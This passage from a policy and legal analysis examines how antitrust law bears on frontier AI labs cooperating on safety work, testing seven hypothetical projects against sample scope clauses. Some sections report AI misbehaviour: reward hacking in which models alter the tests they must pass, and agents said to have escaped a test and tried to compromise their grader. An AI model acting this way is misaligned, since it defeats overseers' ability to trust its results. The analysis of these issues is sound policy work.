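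The president has to start the process. A federal agency then sponsors the agreement and works on the text with industry and the antitrust agencies. Before it takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the FTC chairman and find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defense objective that no less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement and announces meetings, which are open to the public unless defense or confidentiality concerns require closing them. The Attorney General reports the results to Congress every year.

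The Trump administration has used Section 708 twice since 2025. On June 11, 2026, the president authorized agreements that let munitions makers share supply chain information and plan responses to shortages together. Another agreement lets nuclear fuel companies coordinate on capacity from mining to recycling.

A similar agreement on stolen model weights or distillation is easy to imagine, because the sponsors of the 2026 bill describe distillation as a threat to national security. Research on whether models give users truthful answers would fit poorly under such an agreement. A coordinated slowdown would need a finding of necessity from the administration, and the president has called warnings about AI "hoaxes".

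The scope clause in such an agreement would benefit from unusually close scrutiny. It is reviewed by the Attorney General, who has to consider whether something narrower would do and can later modify or end the agreement under the federal rules for these agreements. But the Mondaq primer warns companies not to coordinate until the government has approved the agreement, and then to stay within its terms. If the drafters overlooked a new kind of attack, companies would have to wait for an amendment before working on it together.

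The process takes months even in an emergency. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency took about three months to go from its public meeting on medical supplies in May to a published agreement in August. The extent of the protection is uncertain because no court has published a decision interpreting it. No Attorney General is reported to have rejected a proposed agreement, perhaps because officials settle their objections during drafting.

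### How the deciders compare

Courts are the slowest and most authoritative deciders. They can interpret any scope clause and, when they find a violation, impose a better clause as part of the remedy, but they cannot rewrite a statute's outdated wording. They also tend to see a project after the money is spent, when an error costs the losing side most. The ban on the carmakers sharing emission technology lasted from 1969 until 1982, when a judge approved its replacement.

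| Decider | Speed | Power to correct a bad definition | Effect on private plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer in the room | Minutes | None, except to stop the conversation | None |
| Scope committee | Days or weeks | Can propose changes to the partners' own agreement, but not to a statute | None, though they can use its records |
| Business review letter | Usually months | High before work starts, low afterwards | At most persuasive to a judge |
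| Defense Production Act agreement | Months | High, because the Attorney General approves and can modify the text | A defense, if the companies kept to the terms |
| Court | Years | Can interpret a clause or order a new one, but not rewrite a statute | Decides their claims |

Few of the decision-makers in the table are both fast and authoritative. This is tolerable for a conduct exclusion, because a lawyer can apply it in minutes and a judge will probably apply it the same way. It is a bigger problem for a purpose test, because a judge may decide the case years later based on messages that the lawyer hadn't seen when approving the project. Under a capability exclusion, neither the lawyer nor the judge can decide much without an engineer.

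### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set standards for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July, when he called for the United States to create an organization, mostly funded by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, The Straits Times reports.

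The plan has since moved away from that model in one important respect. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The article's keywords include a possible name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies have confirmed the project, but the name, the date and especially the remit are less certain. It isn't clear whether the body would only publish tests, run them itself, or tell a developer not to release a model.

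FINRA's position is legally secure because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and approves its rules. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut the telephone lines of two outside brokers without explanation. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust suit against the exchange over that order because the SEC had no power to review it. In 1975 the Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC did supervise. An AI body with no supervising agency would be open to antitrust suits, as the exchange was in 1963.

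Its scope clause would therefore matter more. If the body writes tests and each developer sets its own passing score, the arrangement resembles the German carmakers' shared software platform. If members promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to restrict output, and a plaintiff would ask who chose the passing score and which companies it kept out of the market. Gomez's complaint about participation would then be a legal argument as well as a political one.

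One of the Chamber's respondents thought a standards organization might handle safety concerns without any change in the law. The NCRPA's limit on damages extends to such organizations if they notify the government and follow procedures that include openness, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble showing a balance of interests in an organization they ran themselves unless they gave real votes to smaller developers, customers and independent researchers. Even then, the statute protects only the organization, so the three companies would still face triple damages for what their representatives agreed to there.

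## Seven projects tested against single and combined clauses

A lawyer, a committee and a judge may reach different answers about the same project. The table below applies the three sample clauses to seven projects to show which ones the wording settles by itself. It assumes that each clause is in a statute that protects whatever the clause covers. "In" means that the statute protects the project, and "out" means that the companies remain subject to ordinary antitrust law. "Disputed" means that two competent lawyers could disagree. The exclusion clause permits "any research", which the table takes to include exchanging data.

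| Project | Purpose clause | Topic list | Exclusion clause | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sharing prompts that defeat models' refusals | In: the aim is to fix the flaws | In: jailbreak resistance | In: the prompts alone improve no model | A member that suspects a rival of training its products on them |
| 2. Sharing account signals of distillation campaigns | Disputed: it also protects revenue | Disputed: a distiller takes no weights | In: account records teach a model nothing | A customer that several developers wrongly block |
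| 3. A common test for dangerous biological capability | In: the aim is to find the danger | In: dangerous-capability testing | In: measuring a model doesn't improve it | An outside developer whose model does badly |
| 4. A training method that reduces reward hacking and raises task success | Disputed: customers pay for task success | Out: no heading names it | Disputed: the gain depends on the comparison | A partner that leads in coding |
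| 5. An interpretability tool that later makes training cheaper | Disputed: the later use is commercial | In: interpretability | Disputed: same ability at a lower cost | The partner that built most of the tool |
| 6. A pre-release testing standard that members require of business partners | Disputed: it may also shut out rivals | Disputed: the list names testing but not the requirement | Disputed: it bans no boycotts, but a condition of sale is hardly research | A start-up that fails the test |
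| 7. An agreement to delay a release so that a government can test the model | Disputed: a partner that is behind gains time | Out: waiting isn't testing | Out: waiting isn't research | Customers |

The purpose clause rules nothing out and leaves five of the seven projects in dispute. The exclusion clause settles four projects, and the topic list settles five, but one of those five is a useful project that the list rules out.

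### Writing a test and making others pass it

Projects 1 and 3 pass under every clause and resemble what the Frontier Model Forum's members already do. In project 3, each developer runs the test and decides alone how to respond to the score.

Project 6 has a common threshold. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter commentary by aicentral, points out that a company that helps to set one influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. Suppose the members include a cloud company that rents computers to smaller AI developers and requires them to pass the test. According to aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. A cloud company with such a stake could profit when one of its own customers fails a test that OpenAI helped to write. The members may still sincerely want careful suppliers. The sample clauses can't resolve this, because none of them mentions what members may demand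 of outsiders.

### Project 2: signals of distillation

Just Security cites the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, on which signs of distillation developers could usefully share: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behavior and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt itself.

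There is a good security reason to do this, because Chinese laboratories have released distilled models for anyone to download, and those copies don't reliably keep the safeguards of the original. But the security reason is hard to separate from the commercial one. Meserole testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped to cut this lead to between 4 and 6 months. The lead gives defenders time to prepare, and it also lets the companies charge for something that nobody abroad offers.

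Lawmakers also mix the two reasons. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports on a separate proposal that would involve the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of its sponsors said that staying ahead was "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. That is an argument about return on investment. The partners' executives have surely made similar arguments in emails, which a plaintiff would quote under a clause that requires an exclusive purpose.

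The purpose clause also covers only severe harm "from frontier models". A copy that is several months behind the original may not be one.

Under the topic list, the nearest heading is model-weight security, but a distiller doesn't access the weights. The incident-reporting heading would let one developer tell another about a campaign it had stopped, but perhaps not send a daily file of suspicious accounts. The exclusion clause most clearly allows sharing the file, because a list of accounts can't make a model better at anything.

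The most likely objector is someone outside the partnership, such as a university laboratory that studies chatbots. It may send thousands of similar questions and so look like a distiller. If one developer closes its account, the laboratory can go to another, but not if every developer acts on the same list. The exclusion clause does not mention joint refusals.

### Project 4: a cure for reward hacking

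The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a model hacks its reward when it exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task, for example by altering the tests that its program has to pass. This can also happen outside training. Holland & Knight notes that the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July also tried to compromise the system grading them. However, fixing reward hacking also improves the product, because a coding agent that fakes its results is no use to a paying customer.

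*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on easier problems began to hack later than models trained on hard ones, possibly because they earned more of their reward honestly. Among models that did end up hacking, those trained on the easier problems performed about 4% better on the same final test. If two developers told each other which mix of problems worked best, they would be sharing both a safety method and a way to train a stronger model, and nobody could separate the two.

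Whether such a method improves capabilities depends on the model it is compared with. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained coding models in an environment with an exploitable loophole. Its method greatly reduced the hacking, and coding performance recovered. In an environment without the loophole, the same method made no difference beyond chance.

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60% of test problems after honest training, 45% after training in which it learned to cheat, and 59% after training with the new method. The new method's score is 14 points above the cheating model's and one point below the honestly trained model's. The exclusion clause doesn't specify a baseline, so each side would choose the one that suits it.

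A strict reading of the exclusion could also block the more useful remedies. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tried several remedies on a small model, and all of them brought hacking below 20%. Only two preserved the model's legitimate performance well: penalizing the model for detected hacking and filtering examples of cheating out of earlier training data. If the partners took the hacking model as their baseline, a strict exclusion would bar the remedies that restore a model's ability and let them share the ones that make it perform worse. Few developers would use those in their products, so the public would gain little from the cooperation.

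The topic list excludes the method because none of its headings covers reward hacking, but the partners could avoid the exclusion by choosing another technique. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) detects hacking from a pattern in the model's internal activity and adjusts that activity only when the pattern passes a threshold. A lawyer could approve this as interpretability. The list would then permit one remedy and exclude another for the same problem, giving engineers a reason to prefer the permitted one even if it worked less well.

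### Project 5: an interpretability tool that saves money

The research on reward hacking also contains a small version of project 5. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs what a trained model has learned to treat as rewarding, in terms people can interpret, and separates the legitimate features from those that lead to hacking. It then proposes four ways to repair the model. Three need another round of reinforcement learning, which can take a lot of computing power. The fourth, which is simpler, selects answers that already score well on the legitimate features and trains the model on those. The analysis therefore reduces the computing power needed for one kind of training, although only for repairs.

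Suppose two developers build a similar tool together to find out why their models misbehave. Two years later, one of them uses it to choose better training data and needs a quarter less computing power for each model.

Under the purpose clause, the answer depends on when a judge examines the work, because the partners built the tool for safety but its later use is purely commercial. The topic list covers the project throughout, since the tool is still an interpretability tool. The exclusion clause is the hardest to apply. A model that costs less to train gets the same scores as before, so it would not exceed a limit on benchmark gains. But the developer can now buy a third more training for the same money, and its next model will probably be better.

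An antitrust enforcer might find little wrong with this, since competition is supposed to lower costs and the company that found the saving acted alone. The partner that did most of the work on the tool is more likely to complain, as are people who supported the statute because they thought it would not speed up AI. A use limitation, which applies when the commercial use begins, is a better remedy than forbidding the partners to build the tool, because nobody can tell in advance which tools will save money.

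### Project 7: a delay for government testing

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) explain in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the voluntary 30-day government review comes before a developer releases a model even to "trusted partners". According to Just Security, earlier reports had mentioned 90 days. Suppose three developers agree not to release any model until the government has had it for 90 days.

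The topic list covers testing but not waiting, and the exclusion clause permits only research. The ban on exchanging release dates adds little, because the partners could agree on a number of days without mentioning a date. A drafter who wants to prevent restrictions on output therefore has to name those restrictions.

The purpose clause might cover the delay, but the partners don't all gain equally from it. If one company has a model ready in March and another will have one in June, a 90-day wait holds back the first until the second catches up. The second company may have signed mainly for that reason, though it would give the same reason as everyone else.

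Stan reports that the complaint in *Buist* doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one as proof of intent. So unless Congress enacts a purpose test, proving a sincere purpose would not answer the plaintiffs' main claim.

The published legal analyses are mostly pessimistic about agreed pauses. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. A signed agreement to do this risks falling under the per se rule. Felstead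 thinks it is easier to defend an intermediate version in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. But one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

In project 7, the government could replace the auditor. Each developer would promise the government a 90-day pause, and no developer's result would affect another's release. This arrangement is better than using an auditor, but a plaintiff could still allege an agreement if the developers worked out their promises together. Felstead also notes that the commitments, verification and penalties for defecting that would make a pause work are evidence of an agreement.

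Holland & Knight consider a variant in which a developer whose model reaches a given capability must obtain safety certifications before continuing. They expect the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason to decide such a case. Lawrence's argument that preventing a catastrophe increases output is harder to make for project 7 than for a pause after a failed test, because 90 days of testing may find nothing wrong.

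Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior official in the antitrust division, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could expose the developers to a charge of fixing quality. The 90-day rule would expose the members to that charge if they treated 90 days as a maximum.

Some of the benefit is available without any agreement. Just Security suggests that the government could evaluate models earlier, not only just before release. A developer that gave testers access during training could offer them 90 days while delaying its release by much less. It could do this alone, though Just Security thinks companies would want to coordinate on early access too. Holland & Knight points out that the independent evaluators Amodei wants to embed in AI companies don't require coordination either.

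A legal duty would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Senators from both parties have since begun negotiating a bill that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

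The government can also act against one developer at a time. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. The controls lasted 18 days, and Lau and colleagues report that a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, went to court over them. Customers may object to any delay, but they can't claim that a government order is a cartel.

### Requiring every test or any one test

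A drafter who doesn't trust any single clause can join them with "and" or with "or". If the statute requires a project to pass every test, one "out" is enough to exclude it. If any one test will do, one "in" is enough to protect it. Applied to the seven projects, the two rules give these results:

| Rule | In | Disputed | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass every test | 1, 3 | 2, 5, 6 | 4, 7 |
| Pass any one test | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7 | None |

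Requiring every test and accepting any one test each leave three projects in dispute, but only project 6 is in dispute under both rules. Requiring every test hurts honest partners, because two developers whose project is plainly on the list would still have to prove their motives in court. If one test is enough, dishonest partners can choose the clause that suits them. For example, companies that mainly want cheaper training could call their project interpretability, and nobody would have grounds to ask about its purpose.

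The July 2026 U.S. Senate bill uses both the "and" rule and the "or" rule. It requires an exclusive security purpose and a connection to any one of six covered risks. The "or" is fairly safe here, because each risk is narrower than a whole drafting method and the companies must prove their purpose in every case.

### Two simpler combinations

Requiring a project to pass both the purpose clause and the topic list gives the same seven verdicts as requiring all three tests. Adding the exclusion clause only gives an objector to project 5 a second argument. The pair is stricter than either clause alone. The reward-hacking method and the delay fail the pair because they fail the topic list, and the interpretability tool remains in dispute because its status under the purpose clause is disputed.

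The other combination is a topic list with conduct exclusions and no test of purpose or capability. Suppose the exclusions in the sample clause are extended to ban boycotts and agreements about when members release their models. Projects 1, 3 and 5 are then permitted, and projects 4 and 7 are not. Project 6 is permitted in part, because members may write the standard together but may not agree to impose it on others. Only project 2 remains in dispute, and adding a topic heading for the unauthorized copying of models would settle it.

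This combination is the most predictable, and a company lawyer could apply most of it without an engineer. But it rules out the reward-hacking method. It also lets one partner use the interpretability tool to cut its training costs, and the other would have no grounds to object.

### A combined clause

The following text is meant to keep that predictability while recovering some of the lost work. It is for a contract between developers and, like the sample clauses, is illustrative.

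1. The parties may work together on the following subjects, and may exchange the information that the work reasonably requires: (a) attacks that defeat a model's safeguards; (b) theft or unauthorized copying of models, including by mass querying; (c) tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm; (d) understanding, monitoring and controlling how models behave, including when they cheat in training; (e) safety and security incidents. Each subject includes defenses.
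2. No party may exchange prices, costs, product plans or release dates with another party. No party may agree with another on whether or when any of them develops or releases a model, whom any of them deals with, or how far any of them may go in making its models safe. This paragraph does not prevent a party from doing what a law requires.
3. A party may pass a training method to another only after an independent reviewer finds that the method improves general capabilities no more than its safety benefit reasonably requires. The reviewer must compare the method with training in which the model did not cheat.
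4. A party may use what it receives only for work on the subjects in paragraph 1. It may use a result for other purposes once the parties have published that result.
5. If it is unclear whether paragraph 1 covers a project, the parties may proceed only if the project's primary purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm.
6. Paragraph 2 prevails over all the others. Paragraphs 3 and 4 prevail over paragraph 1.
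7. The parties must review paragraph 1 every year. A subject that they have not renewed for two years closes to new projects, but existing projects may continue.

Paragraph 6 puts the conduct exclusions first because a lawyer at a meeting can apply them immediately. It puts purpose last because purpose takes longest to prove and matters only when the list is unclear. The clause uses "primary" instead of "exclusive" for the same reason. Partners with a commercial motive can't use a good purpose to escape the conduct exclusions, and most honest partners never have to prove their motives.

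Paragraph 7 combines a review date with protection for existing work, so that a missed renewal does less damage than the lapses of the 2015 cybersecurity statute did. That statute's expiry date may also have done some good by prompting Congress to reconsider its provisions. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the renewal would add a definition of AI and update the procedures for sharing.

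### The seven projects under the combined clause

| Project | Verdict | What people could still dispute | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompts that defeat refusals | In | Whether a recipient used them only for safety | None |
| 2. Signals of distillation | In | Whether an account really belongs to a distiller | Joint decisions to block an account |
| 3. Biological capability test | In | Whether a score reveals a product plan | Some early warnings about unreleased models |
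| 4. Cure for reward hacking | Disputed until the reviewer decides | How much capability gain the safety benefit requires | Methods with large extra gains, and time |
| 5. Interpretability tool | In, but cheaper training only after publication | Whether a saving came from the tool | Savings that the partners want to keep secret |
| 6. Testing standard | Writing it is in, and agreeing to impose it is out | Whether members made similar demands independently | Joint pressure on careless suppliers |
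| 7. Delay for government testing | Out, unless a law requires it | Whether similar delays hide an agreement | Longer tests that no company will offer alone |

The combined clause settles the scope of projects 2, 5 and 6, the three that stay in dispute when a project has to pass every test. It does so by naming distillation, regulating the later use of the tool, and separating the standard from the duty to apply it. The remaining disputes over those projects are mostly about evidence. For example, if two cloud companies turn away a start-up in the same week, the start-up will suspect an agreement, and the companies' emails may show whether there was one.

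Project 4 still requires a scientific judgment. With the invented scores above, the reviewer would approve the method at once, because it does no better than honest training. Changing the mix of training problems is harder to assess, because the reviewer would have to estimate whether the developers could have delayed hacking as much with a smaller gain in performance, and competent reviewers might disagree. But this question is narrower than whether the partners had an exclusive purpose, and the partners get an answer before they share the method. The early answer doesn't help if they invent the method together, because both companies then already know how it works. In that case only paragraph 4 applies, and it allows them to use the method to control their models.

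The publication rule in paragraph 4 is a compromise. It prevents the partners from gaining a private advantage over smaller developers, who can read the same paper. But anyone who wanted the clause to keep AI development from speeding up will dislike it, since a published method cuts costs for the whole industry. A permanent ban on commercial use would satisfy them better, but it would be difficult to enforce because engineers who spend two years learning what makes a model train well will take that knowledge back to their other work.

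Excluding the delay is the greatest loss. If Just Security is right that no company wants to be the only one to give the government extra weeks, some models will reach the public after less testing, even though every developer would have accepted more. The July bill instead protects the delay.

There is a case for allowing such delays, but not in a general clause on safety research. Every other project on the list leaves each company free to release its models when it likes, and an exception for delays would weaken the rule that makes the rest of the clause easy to apply. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey thought that any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance, because anything less risked a slippery slope. Felstead also wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Congress could write a separate provision for government testing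 that limits how long a delay can last. Each company should remain free to test for longer, and the government should decide when its own test is finished.
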